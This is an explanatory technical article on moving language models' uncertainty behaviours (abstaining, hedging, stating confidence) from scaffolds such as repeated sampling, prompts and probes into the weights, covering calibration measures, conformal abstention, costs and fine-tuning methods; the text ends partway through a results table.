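# Training a language model's uncertainty behaviours into its weights

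## What it means to move an uncertainty behaviour into the weights

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When asked for a fact, the model will usually give an answer whether or not the correct one was in its training data, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones.

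When a model is unsure of an answer, two other behaviours would often serve the user better. It can abstain, which means declining to answer, or it can hedge, which means answering with words or a number that express less than full confidence. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), classes both as abstention. Keeping them separate is more useful, because only a hedge gives the user an answer to check.

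A developer can get either behaviour without changing the weights. They can prompt the model to decline when unsure, or write a program that compares several answers to the same question or applies a threshold to a score read from the model's internal activations. These methods are scaffolds, meaning they sit outside the weights and shape the model's behaviour at run time. Internalising a behaviour means training the model until it shows that behaviour without the scaffold it used to need. The reasons for and against doing this mostly concern cost and control. But each behaviour has several parts, and training can copy one part while losing another.

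### One question, asked ten times

In an invented example, someone wants to know the year a minor nineteenth-century composer died. A program asks a model the question ten times, with random sampling on so that the answers can differ. Six answers give 1874 (some as a bare number, some in a full sentence), two give 1847, one gives 1871 and one gives 1878. The program groups the answers by meaning. The largest group contains 60% of them, which is below the required 70%, so the program prints "I don't know".

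The program did three things here. It produced a *signal*, a number for how unsure the model is; applied a *decision rule*, which turns that number into an answer, a hedge or an abstention; and supplied an *expression*, the words the user sees. Each of these can be changed separately. If the rule had required only 50% agreement, the same signal would have led to the answer 1874. With a different expression, the user would have read "probably 1874, but check".

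Without the program, the model must produce the same behaviour in a single reply, with no access to the other nine. Before the first word of that reply, its activations must already represent how much its answers would have varied, and some part of the computation must distinguish agreement of 0.6 from agreement of 0.7 or more. The untrained model puts about 60% of its probability on some wording of 1874, whereas the trained one must put nearly all of it on some wording of a refusal. On a neighbouring question, where nine answers in ten agree, the probabilities should stay roughly where they were. A model that had only learned to decline questions about obscure composers would correctly decline the first question but would also decline the neighbouring one, which it should answer.

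The scaffold's decisions are also noisier than they look. If the model's true chance of producing 1874 is 60%, ten draws will contain seven or more 1874s about 38% of the time, and the program will answer in those cases. Another run on the same question may reverse the decision. Presumably nobody wants to train that noise into the model, so the better target is the decision that a much larger number of samples would give.

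### Which part comes from where

The ten-sample program supplies everything except the answers themselves. Other scaffolds supply less:

| Scaffold | Signal | Decision rule | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, 70% agreement, fixed message | The program | The program | The program |
| Prompt: decline if less than 70% sure | The model | The prompt | The model |
| Probe (a small classifier on the activations) with a threshold | The model, through the probe | The program | The program |
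| Prompt: answer and give a percentage | The model | The user | The model, in the prompt's format |

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, sort methods similarly, with one column for the uncertainty signal and one for the mechanism that acts on it. There is also experimental evidence that signal and rule are separate inside a model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a thousand factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. The earlier probability was about ten times as strong a predictor of declining as the question's difficulty or surface features. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline at roughly 77% confidence.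 The researchers had urged caution in the prompt but had not given the model that figure.

The team then changed one part at a time. Stating a threshold in the prompt, anywhere from 0 to 100%, changed how often GPT-4o declined, but the confidence recorded beforehand still predicted which questions it declined. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, they changed the confidence signal by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations. Abstention ranged from 7.0% at one extreme to 66.5% at the other. About two thirds of that effect came through shifted confidence and about a quarter through a shifted rule, so the intervention only partly separated the two.

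A prompted model does not follow the rule in its prompt literally, which matters if it will be used as a teacher. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it declined half the time at an instructed threshold of only 46%, whereas a literal reading of the instruction would put the threshold for this at 80%. The wording that worked on GPT-4o also had little effect on Gemma, which needed a paraphrase. These results come from multiple-choice questions, where declining is just one more digit to output, and the behaviour may well be less neat with free-text answers.

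Stated confidence can also diverge from the internal signal. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 open-weight models stated with the probability they gave to their chosen answers. The average correlation across questions was only 0.135. Stated confidence tended to bunch near the top of the scale, especially in instruction-tuned models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same bunching in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and attributes it to a "readout failure", in which an informative signal inside the model does not reach its words. Kumaran's probes fit that diagnosis. They could predict both the output probability and the stated confidence from Gemma's activations just before the answer, although the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4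 across the models. If the diagnosis is right, training is easier than it might seem, because it only has to connect an existing signal to the model's words.

The wording can take several forms, and the form determines what training carries over. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedging words such as "might", an outright "I don't know", and a score from 1 to 5. Training the model to reply "I don't know" to the composer question carries over the rule's verdict and the refusal wording. It also fixes the threshold at 70%, so a hospital that wants 90% would have to train the model again. Training it to reply "1874, about 60% sure" carries over the signal and a wording for it, and leaves the rule to whoever reads the answer. Training can also carry over the signal alone. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict, from the activations, how scattered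 the sampled answers would be, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small separate estimator to predict the whole distribution of sampled meanings. Both methods remove the need for the ten samples without changing what the model writes.

### The measures

**Sampled confidence** is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning, counted for the largest group: 0.6 for the composer. It ignores how the other four answers fall. **Semantic entropy**, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, takes the whole spread into account:

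SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) · log p(c | x)

Here x is the question, the sum runs over all distinct meanings c, and p(c | x) is the total probability of every wording that carries the meaning c. Nobody can list every wording, so in practice a program samples some answers, and a second model groups those that entail each other. The original method weights each group by the probabilities of its sequences. A simpler variant, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy, counts the answers in each group. With shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the composer question scores 1.09 (in natural logarithms). Ten identical answers would score 0, and ten different ones would score 2.30. If the other four answers had all been 1847, the entropy would drop to 0.67 while sampled confidence stayed at 0.6.

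Both numbers measure how much the model's answers agree with each other. A model whose training data repeated a misprint may give the same wrong year ten times out of ten, with a sampled confidence of 1 and an entropy of 0. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty, the variability of a model's responses, from confidence, its belief that a particular output is correct, and notes that researchers often use uncertainty to estimate confidence.

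**Calibration** compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. If its scores are calibrated, 60% of the answers it scores at 0.6 are right. If a model states 90% confidence on a hundred answers and gets seventy right, the gap is 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over bands of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration alone is a low bar. A model that is right half the time and says "50%" to everything is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user tell which answers to trust.

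**Discrimination** is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, then three of the four right–wrong pairs are in the correct order and AUROC is 0.75. A model that always says 50% gets 0.5, the same as chance.

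The **Brier score** depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The four answers just given score (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 4, or about 0.19, while saying 50% for all of them would score 0.25. The Brier score is *proper*, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.24 if it reports 0.6, and 0.40 if it reports certainty. Some researchers use the Brier score as a training reward for this reason.

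A hedge can also accurately express the model's confidence when the answer is wrong. Hedging is faithful when its strength matches the model's own sampled confidence. If that confidence is 0.6 that a composer died in 1874, "probably 1874" is faithful and "certainly 1874" is unfaithful, whether or not he died that year.

**Coverage** is the share of questions the model answers. **Over-abstention** means declining questions that it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right when it answers them all. When allowed to refuse, it answers 70 and gets 63 right. Its coverage is 70%, and its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 75% to 90%. But it now refuses 12 of the 75 questions it had answered correctly, an over-abstention rate of 16%. Wen and colleagues list a cruder version that counts every refusal of an answerable question, whether or not the model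 would have got it right.

The trade-off was much worse for GPT-4o in Kumaran's experiment. With the option to decline, it answered 43.4% of questions (its coverage), and its accuracy on those was 69.1%, up from 63.7% without the option. Per thousand questions, wrong answers fell from 363 to 134 and right ones from 637 to 300. The signal was good, with an AUROC of 0.90, so a strict cut-off at the same coverage should have raised accuracy much further, and the weak part was probably the rule for when to decline.

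Chow's classic 1970 result sets the cut-off for declining by comparing the penalty for declining with the penalty for a wrong answer. If declining carries 0.3 times the penalty of a wrong answer, the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. This assumes calibrated confidence, so the 70% rule for the composer is right for those penalties only if answers with 70% agreement are correct 70% of the time.

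### Missing facts and questions without an answer

The composer died in a particular year, and a better-informed model would have that fact, but this one lacks it. The question "Who won the championship in 2019?" is different because it doesn't name a sport. The model might name a football club six times and a tennis player four times, and each answer is right on some reading. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from ambiguity or noise in the task itself *aleatoric*.

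The ten-sample program scores both questions at 0.6 and prints "I don't know" for both. For the championship question, the model should instead ask which sport the user means. According to Lin and colleagues, ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or a handover to someone else. In theory, one could tell the cases apart by consulting many models that fit the training data equally well. Disagreement between the models would indicate missing knowledge, and a spread of answers within each model would indicate ambiguity. A deployed language model is a single set of weights, so repeated sampling mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

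Agreement can also mislead in the other direction. Asked "What number am I thinking of?", a model might say 7 nine times out of ten, and the program would pass the answer on. A model trained on the program's verdicts will learn both mistakes unless someone labels the unanswerable questions separately. The activations may contain enough information to do better. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small probes distinguished inherently unanswerable questions from ones a larger model could answer.

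### Four ways to train

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on written examples. A developer pairs the composer question with the response "I don't know", and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token of that response more probable. Wen and colleagues describe one recipe in which researchers replace a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and fine-tune on the result. These examples don't include the number 0.6. The model will learn to refuse based on whatever feature separates the refused questions from the answered ones, which may not be its own uncertainty.

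*Preference optimisation* uses pairs of responses to the same question, one marked as better. "I don't know" is marked as better than "1874" for the question about the composer, but the answer is marked as better than a refusal for the neighbouring question, where nine answers agreed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the model being trained from drifting far from that copy. An older method trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then optimises the language model against the reward model's scores.

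In *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating written responses. A program scores each attempt against an answer key, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The training is on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model generates the text. A designer might give 1 point for the right year, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong year. The size of the penalty then sets the decision rule, as Chow's costs do.

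*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher, often on the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which hold more information than a single sampled text. In context distillation, the teacher and student can start as the same network, but only the teacher sees a prompt such as "decline if you are less than 70% sure". The ten-sample program is harder to distil this way because it reaches its verdict by counting, which gives the student no next-token probabilities to match. A developer has to write the verdict, or the 0.6, into a target response and then train the student on it with ordinary SFT. Lin and colleagues also warn that a student may not inherit its teacher's calibration, because a smaller student fails on questions that the teacher can answer, and the teacher's level of confidence is then too high for the student.

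## Why train it in, and what a scaffold does better

The ten-sample program generates ten answers to every question, and it only helps users whose provider has installed it. A developer who releases a model's weights can't control what other companies build around them. If the weights produce the behaviour, every user gets it in a single reply.

With a prompt, the model also generates only one reply, and a prompt is much easier to add than a sampling loop. The usual objection is that models don't follow prompts.

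### Telling a model what a wrong answer costs

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this objection on eleven models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered 1,319 school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark), 1,273 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Under the scoring rules in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompt also asked the model to maximise its expected score. A control prompt allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no points.

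The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. On the medical questions, no model abstained under any of the five prompts, across about 70,000 answers. Between 6% and 36% of those answers were wrong. A model that gets 10% wrong at a penalty of 25 averages −1.6 points per question, so it would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time, which scores 0.

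Some of the flat results are less damning than they look. At a penalty of 1, declining improves the expected score only when the model is less than 50% sure. The models got 85–96% of the maths problems right, so they may have had little reason to decline at that penalty. The answer key is also doubtful in one of the two cases the paper prints in detail. In that problem, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary then rose by 40%. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that Lylah's raise was unclear and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then answered 99,076.92. That is the correct combined salary if both salaries rose by 40%, though the paper presents it as a wrong answer given against the model's own better judgement. In the other case, R1 declined a problem about kittens at a penalty of 25, although the answer is simply 7 + 21 + 12 = 40.

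Mohamadi and colleagues conclude from these results that good abstention "requires training-time intervention, not inference-time instruction". Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, puts the same kind of penalty into the reward during reinforcement learning. Their evidence for it may be good, but the prompting test doesn't rule out other remedies.

Their own results on science questions point the other way, because the models did respond to the prompt. GPT-4o's abstention rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still far too low, since at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only when it is 99% sure, and no model got more than 74% of these questions right. GPT-4o also declined more than half of the questions in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, another multiple-choice test, where the prompt urged caution.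 When Kumaran's team wanted a particular threshold, they stated it as a percentage, whereas in the points test the model had to work out that a penalty of 25 implies a threshold of 96%. Models may be failing at that step.

The test also covers only one kind of scaffold, a prompt that states penalties. A program that counts samples or reads a probe doesn't rely on the model following instructions, so a model's failure to respond to those penalties is no evidence against it. The prompts for the models trained with Reinforced Hesitation still included an instruction allowing "I don't know", so the training had not removed the need for a prompt.

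### A prompt that does change abstention

I-CALM (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a prompting method. Its prompt requires the model to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, lists payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and sets out five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering has a higher expected payoff than "I don't know" only above 70% confidence, the same threshold the ten-sample program uses.

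To check whether the model was declining the right questions, the researchers also used the prompt to request a best guess after every "I don't know". They graded these guesses to count how many wrong and right answers the model had withheld. The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. The table compares I-CALM with a plain question and with a prompt that simply permits "I don't know".

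| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
| | Permission to decline | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| | Permission to decline | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
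| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.3% |
| | Permission to decline | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 19.5% |

I-CALM cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers per thousand questions from about 517 to 200, and its right answers from about 453 to 364. The paper's appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier of a different model, GPT-5.5, so it isn't entirely clear which model produced these numbers. Prompts can change abstention a great deal, but their effects are erratic. The same sentence permitting abstention made Llama decline nearly every question and Gemini decline 30% of them, while a similar sentence had almost no effect on the models in the medical test.

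Each part of I-CALM helps. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence number, it answered only 25% and was worse at choosing which questions to refuse. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong.

Zong and colleagues also tried a simpler scaffold, a program that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and keeps the top ones. When set to answer as many questions as I-CALM did, the ranking worked better for GPT-5 mini, with 32.3% of its answers wrong and 17.8% of the right ones withheld. They report that I-CALM improves on the best such alternative by 28.7% on average, measured by the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. That average combines a loss of about 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of about 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of it comes from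 Llama, the weakest model.

I-CALM did little on SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions. GPT-5 mini declined about a quarter of the questions and withheld 17% of its right answers, but the share of wrong answers among those it did answer fell only from 87.3% to 87.1%. Ranking by stated confidence reduced that share only to 84.6%. When a model knows so few of the answers, neither scaffold does much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

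The payoff experiments help explain why the two papers disagree. Zong and colleagues left out the principles and raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, but GPT-5 mini's error share stayed at about 42%. When they instead raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40, the share fell to 28.5%. Mohamadi and colleagues varied only the penalty and kept the reward for declining at 0, so they may have been adjusting the part of the prompt that models respond to least.

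Even changing the size of the reward for declining doesn't reliably control the model's confidence threshold, though. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 imply thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so coverage should fall as the reward rises. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's coverage was 58.9%, 56.4%, 59.1% and 60.5%. The model seems to respond to the presence of a reward without calculating the threshold it implies. A prompt like this can make a model more cautious in general, but a deployer who needs a particular threshold will have to apply it outside the model.

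### Changing the threshold and removing it

An engineer can change the ten-sample program's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, and the new rule applies from the next question. A model trained to refuse has no such setting. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to add one by training a single model on varying penalties stated in its prompt, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty.

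A program is also easy to remove. If a new version of the model gives correct answers about more composers, or if users would rather have a doubtful date than none, an engineer can switch off the check without changing the model. The program can also log the answers it withholds, so someone can later count how many were right. A trained refusal leaves no such record, so recovering the answer means asking again and hoping the model produces a guess.

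A model trained to state its confidence, instead of refusing, keeps most of these advantages.

### How conformal abstention sets a threshold

A threshold outside the model can also carry a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction methods use held-out data to put a limit on a model's errors, without assuming anything about how the model works. In the standard form, the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. Conformal abstention adapts the idea to a system that gives one answer or none. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a version that limits the share of wrong answers among those the system gives.

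Suppose the owner of the ten-sample program wants at most 10% of its answers to be wrong. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The owner fixes the limit α = 0.10 and a tolerated chance δ = 0.05 that the procedure will pick a bad threshold.
2. They list the candidate thresholds before looking at any results. With ten samples there are ten levels of agreement, from 0.1 to 1.0, so K = 10.
3. They run the program on 2,000 questions with known answers, and record the agreement on each one and whether the most common answer was right.
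4. For each candidate they count the n answers that would pass and the number of those that are wrong.
5. They add a safety margin to the observed error rate, because 2,000 questions are only a sample.
6. They choose the most permissive threshold whose error rate, margin included, is still at or below 10%. If none qualifies, the procedure reports that the model can't meet the limit with this score.

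The simpler of the paper's two margins comes from Hoeffding's inequality and gives the upper bound

B = (wrong answers / n) + √( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter. It finds the highest true error rate at which so few wrong answers would still have a δ/K chance of turning up. With invented counts for three of the ten thresholds, the calculation gives:

| Agreement required | Answers given | Wrong | Observed error | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
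|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 32 | 4% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 1,200 | 96 | 8% | 12.7% | 10.2% |

With Hoeffding's bound, the owner must set the threshold at 0.9, and the model answers 40% of questions. Clopper–Pearson allows a threshold of 0.8, so the model can answer half. The original 70% rule fails under both bounds, although its observed error was only 8%. More calibration questions would shrink the margin and might let it pass.

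Dividing δ by K corrects for trying ten thresholds. Each bound has a small chance of being too low, and the procedure favours low bounds. If that chance is 0.5% for each of the ten, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%. Implementations should follow the theorem in Dong and Shinnou rather than the printed algorithm, which tries every score observed in the calibration data and omits the correction.

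The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, the true error rate among answers that pass the chosen threshold is at most 10%. That rate is an average over all those answers, so the error rate on questions about composers could be 30% if lower rates on other subjects made up for it. The guarantee doesn't cover how many questions the system will answer. It also depends on answers being correctly labelled as right or wrong, so mistakes in the answer key, like the one in the salary problem, make the guarantee wrong to the same degree.

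The main assumption is *exchangeability*. The calibration questions and the future ones must be like draws from a single pool, so that their order doesn't matter. If the owner calibrates on questions about well-known composers and users ask about obscure ones, the guarantee no longer holds. The model and its sampling settings must also stay fixed.

This is why new weights need a new calibration. The 10% limit depends on how a particular model's scores relate to its errors, and training can change both. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the model more repetitive, so that 300 more calibration questions reach 0.8 agreement, and 90 of the new answers are wrong. The program still uses the 0.8 threshold, but errors among the answers that meet it have risen from 60 in 1,000 to 150 in 1,300, or 11.5%. The owner has to run the new model on the calibration questions and choose a new threshold. They can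 reuse the old questions, provided that nobody trained on them or used the earlier results to tune the training. At 200 tokens per sample, the rerun takes 4 million tokens, which is little compute, but someone has to remember to do it after every update.

A developer can get a guarantee for a trained behaviour in the same way. If a model refuses by itself, the developer can count the errors among its answers to held-out questions and compute a single bound on its error rate. But if that bound is too high, say 13%, the developer has no threshold to tighten and can only train the model further. A model that states its confidence is easier to certify, because Dong and Shinnou's method works with any score, including a percentage written in a single reply. Zong and colleagues describe a certified threshold of this kind for the confidence that I-CALM elicits.

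### What ten samples cost

If each answer takes 200 tokens, generating ten answers instead of one adds 1,800 tokens per question, or 1.8 billion tokens over a million questions. At an assumed price of $1 per million output tokens, the extra cost would be $1,800, and at $10 it would be $18,000.

Training also uses tokens, and *Honesty over Accuracy* reports the settings needed to estimate how many. Mohamadi and colleagues trained each of their 4-billion-parameter maths models for up to 150 steps on a single machine with four or eight GPUs. Each step used 256 problems with eight attempts at each, so a full 150-step run generated 307,200 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, so the run generated at most 1.26 billion tokens, fewer than the sampling program adds when answering a million questions.

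Updating the weights takes extra computation. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times the computation of a forward pass, which would bring the run to the equivalent of about 5 billion tokens at most. Not sampling ten times per question would save that much computation after about 2.8 million questions. A large chat service would reach that number quickly. A hospital tool that answers a thousand questions a day would need more than seven years, and by then its owner would surely have replaced the model and repeated the training. Training separate models for several thresholds would multiply the computation required.

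This calculation only counts against repeated sampling. I-CALM needs only a single reply and roughly 200 words of instructions, and a probe adds very little computation to a reply the model is already writing. A sampling program can also save money by drawing short answers of 20 tokens and writing the full reply once. At high volume, cost is a good reason to stop sampling ten times, but a prompt or a probe may save nearly as much as training does.

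### The call for "native" uncertainty

Another argument for training is that the scaffolds measure the wrong thing. In the ICML paper *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty scores for language models amount to unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy, for example, groups answers without checking them against the truth, so an error the model repeats looks certain. They make the same criticism of a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true, arguing that it too measures only the model's confidence in its answer.

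They also show how little the scores agree. On a set of science questions with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, they took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy and the model's judgement of its own answers had an overlap of 0.08, measured as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of 100 questions, that means about 15 in common, compared with about 10 for two random sets. At least one of the two scores must be a poor guide to which questions are riskiest.

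Chen and colleagues propose, among other things, post-training models for "native" uncertainty. They argue that existing methods try to extract a signal from a model that nobody trained to express one. They say developers should reward models for opening an answer with an accurate marker, such as "I am confident that" or "It is possible that", and they expect this to reorganise the model's internal representations around claims of validity. They offer no experiment to support that expectation, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that training on human preferences has often made models sound more authoritative than they should.

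The paper considers the natural objection that uncertainty describes a belief, so a model that has learned a misprint as fact *should* report high confidence in it. On this view, the fault is in what the model learned.

Chen and colleagues answer that a score that accurately reflects a model's confidence is no use as a safeguard when the model is confident in something false, and that researchers already grade these scores by whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

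That answer is fair, but it doesn't favour training over scaffolds. Chen and colleagues want supervision, meaning that someone checks the confidence against correct answers. A probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong has that supervision and is outside the model's weights, and they explicitly exempt such probes from their criticism. They also recommend conformal prediction. In the procedure above, repeated false dates count as errors in the calibration data, and if too many answers with full agreement are wrong, no threshold passes.

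Training can teach a model to doubt a false belief only if something in the question or the activations distinguishes that belief from a true one. Answers labelled right or wrong may reveal such a pattern, for instance that the model is usually wrong about minor composers even when its sampled answers agree. The samples alone can't reveal this, so a model trained to match its sampled confidence will stay just as sure of the misprinted date.

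## Fine-tuning a model to state the confidence that sampling reveals

To train a model to answer "1874, about 60% sure", a developer needs thousands of example answers, each with a confidence attached. The developer can sample the model repeatedly on each question and use the share of samples that agree with the answer as its confidence. This takes no answer key, but it trains the model to state how consistent its answers are. To train the model to state how likely an answer is to be right, the developer can first use questions with known answers to measure how often answers with a given share are correct, then attach that rate instead.

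### Correcting the shares with an answer key

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, use corrected shares. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers each of 20,000 questions 100 times.
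2. A program merges the answers that mean the same. For multiple choice, it only has to extract the chosen option and standardise punctuation and capitals.
3. The program works out each distinct answer's share of the 100 samples, checks the answers against the key, and fits a curve that converts a share into a chance of being right.
4. It sorts the corrected chances into five equal bands and writes the band's name after the answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
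5. The developer fine-tunes the same model on these annotated answers.

The curve comes from isotonic regression, which fits the data as closely as possible without letting the estimated chance of being right fall as the share rises. Suppose answers with shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are right 40%, 50% and 44% of the time, with equally many answers at each share. The regression averages the last two and assigns both 47%. The composer's date has a share of 0.6, so the training example becomes "1874 (with medium confidence)".

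The table compares the confidence the trained model states in a single reply with the confidence the untrained model states when asked and with a score based on 20 samples.

| Model and questions | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
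| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

The trained model outperformed the score based on 20 samples in every comparison, which is surprising because it learned from samples. The most likely reason is that its training used 20,000 questions labelled with correct answers, while the sampling score used none. The researchers also grouped every competing score into five bands to match the trained model's five labels, which may have removed some of the sampling score's ranking information.

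Correcting the shares made a large difference to Llama on SocialIQA, where AUROC was only 0.680 without the correction. The correction never reverses the order of two shares, and AUROC depends only on order, so the difference may come from grouping the shares into five bands. If a model usually repeats itself, most of its shares are above 0.8 and nearly every training example has the label "very high confidence". The correction spreads those examples over several labels.

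The correction needs questions that the model hasn't trained on. Hager and colleagues tested this with two versions of T5, an older Google model. When the calibration questions were new to the model, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751, against 0.667 for a score based on token probabilities. The other version had already trained on those questions, and its token-probability score did better than its stated confidence, at 0.892 against 0.873. A developer who doesn't know what was in a model's training data can't be sure which case applies.

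The gain in AUROC came with a loss of accuracy, between 0.9 and 8.1 points in the table. Some of that loss may be hard to avoid, because the training data needs to include wrong answers with low confidence attached, and an example that reads "1847 (with very low confidence)" also trains the model to answer 1847. With no wrong answers in its training data, one T5 model got 52.9% of questions right and had an AUROC of 0.723. With up to two wrong answers per question, its accuracy fell to 44.9% and its AUROC rose to 0.751. In the experiments with Llama and Ministral, the researchers allowed at most one wrong answer per question.

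Most of the computation goes into the samples. For SocialIQA, sampling took 350 GPU-hours, whereas fine-tuning a model took three hours on two GPUs.

### Hedges that leave the answers alone

A developer can train on all of the model's sampled answers, in the proportions in which the model produced them, instead of choosing among them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It uses the raw proportions and needs no answer key.

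FUT draws ten answers from the model for each of 5,654 PopQA questions. It estimates the confidence of each answer as the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, then looks up a matching hedge in a table based on studies of how people interpret hedging words. For example, "possible" covers confidences from 0.4 to 0.55, and "likely" covers 0.55 to 0.7. In one version, another language model works the hedge into the answer, and in the other, a program adds a short sentence at the end, such as "It is likely."

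In the composer example, each 1874 answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 0.56, which the table maps to "likely". Each 1847 answer agrees with one of the other nine, or 0.11, which maps to "almost impossible". The 1871 and 1878 answers agree with no others, so their hedge is "impossible". The training set therefore contains the original ten answers with hedges added: six with 1874 as likely, two with 1847 as almost impossible, and one each with 1871 and 1878 as impossible.

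The argument that FUT preserves the model's beliefs generalises this. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to question x, and let f be the procedure that adds the hedge. The hedged responses r then have the distribution

p′(r | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y for which f(y) = r

Since f never changes the year, the responses that gave 1874 still do, and their total probability is still 0.6. Fine-tuning on samples from p′ pushes the model towards that distribution.

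This holds exactly for the training target, which a trained model only approximates. To measure how closely, the researchers drew 20 answers per question from OLMo 2 13B, an open model, before and after training, and compared how often each meaning occurred. The difference was close to that between two sets of 20 answers from the model before this training.

The faithfulness score is one minus the gap between how sure a response sounds and the model's sampled confidence, averaged over bands of confidence. It is 1 for a perfectly faithful model and about 0.5 for a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence. The main baseline is a prompt that asks the model to express its uncertainty.

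| OLMo 2 13B | Faithfulness, PopQA | Accuracy, PopQA | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
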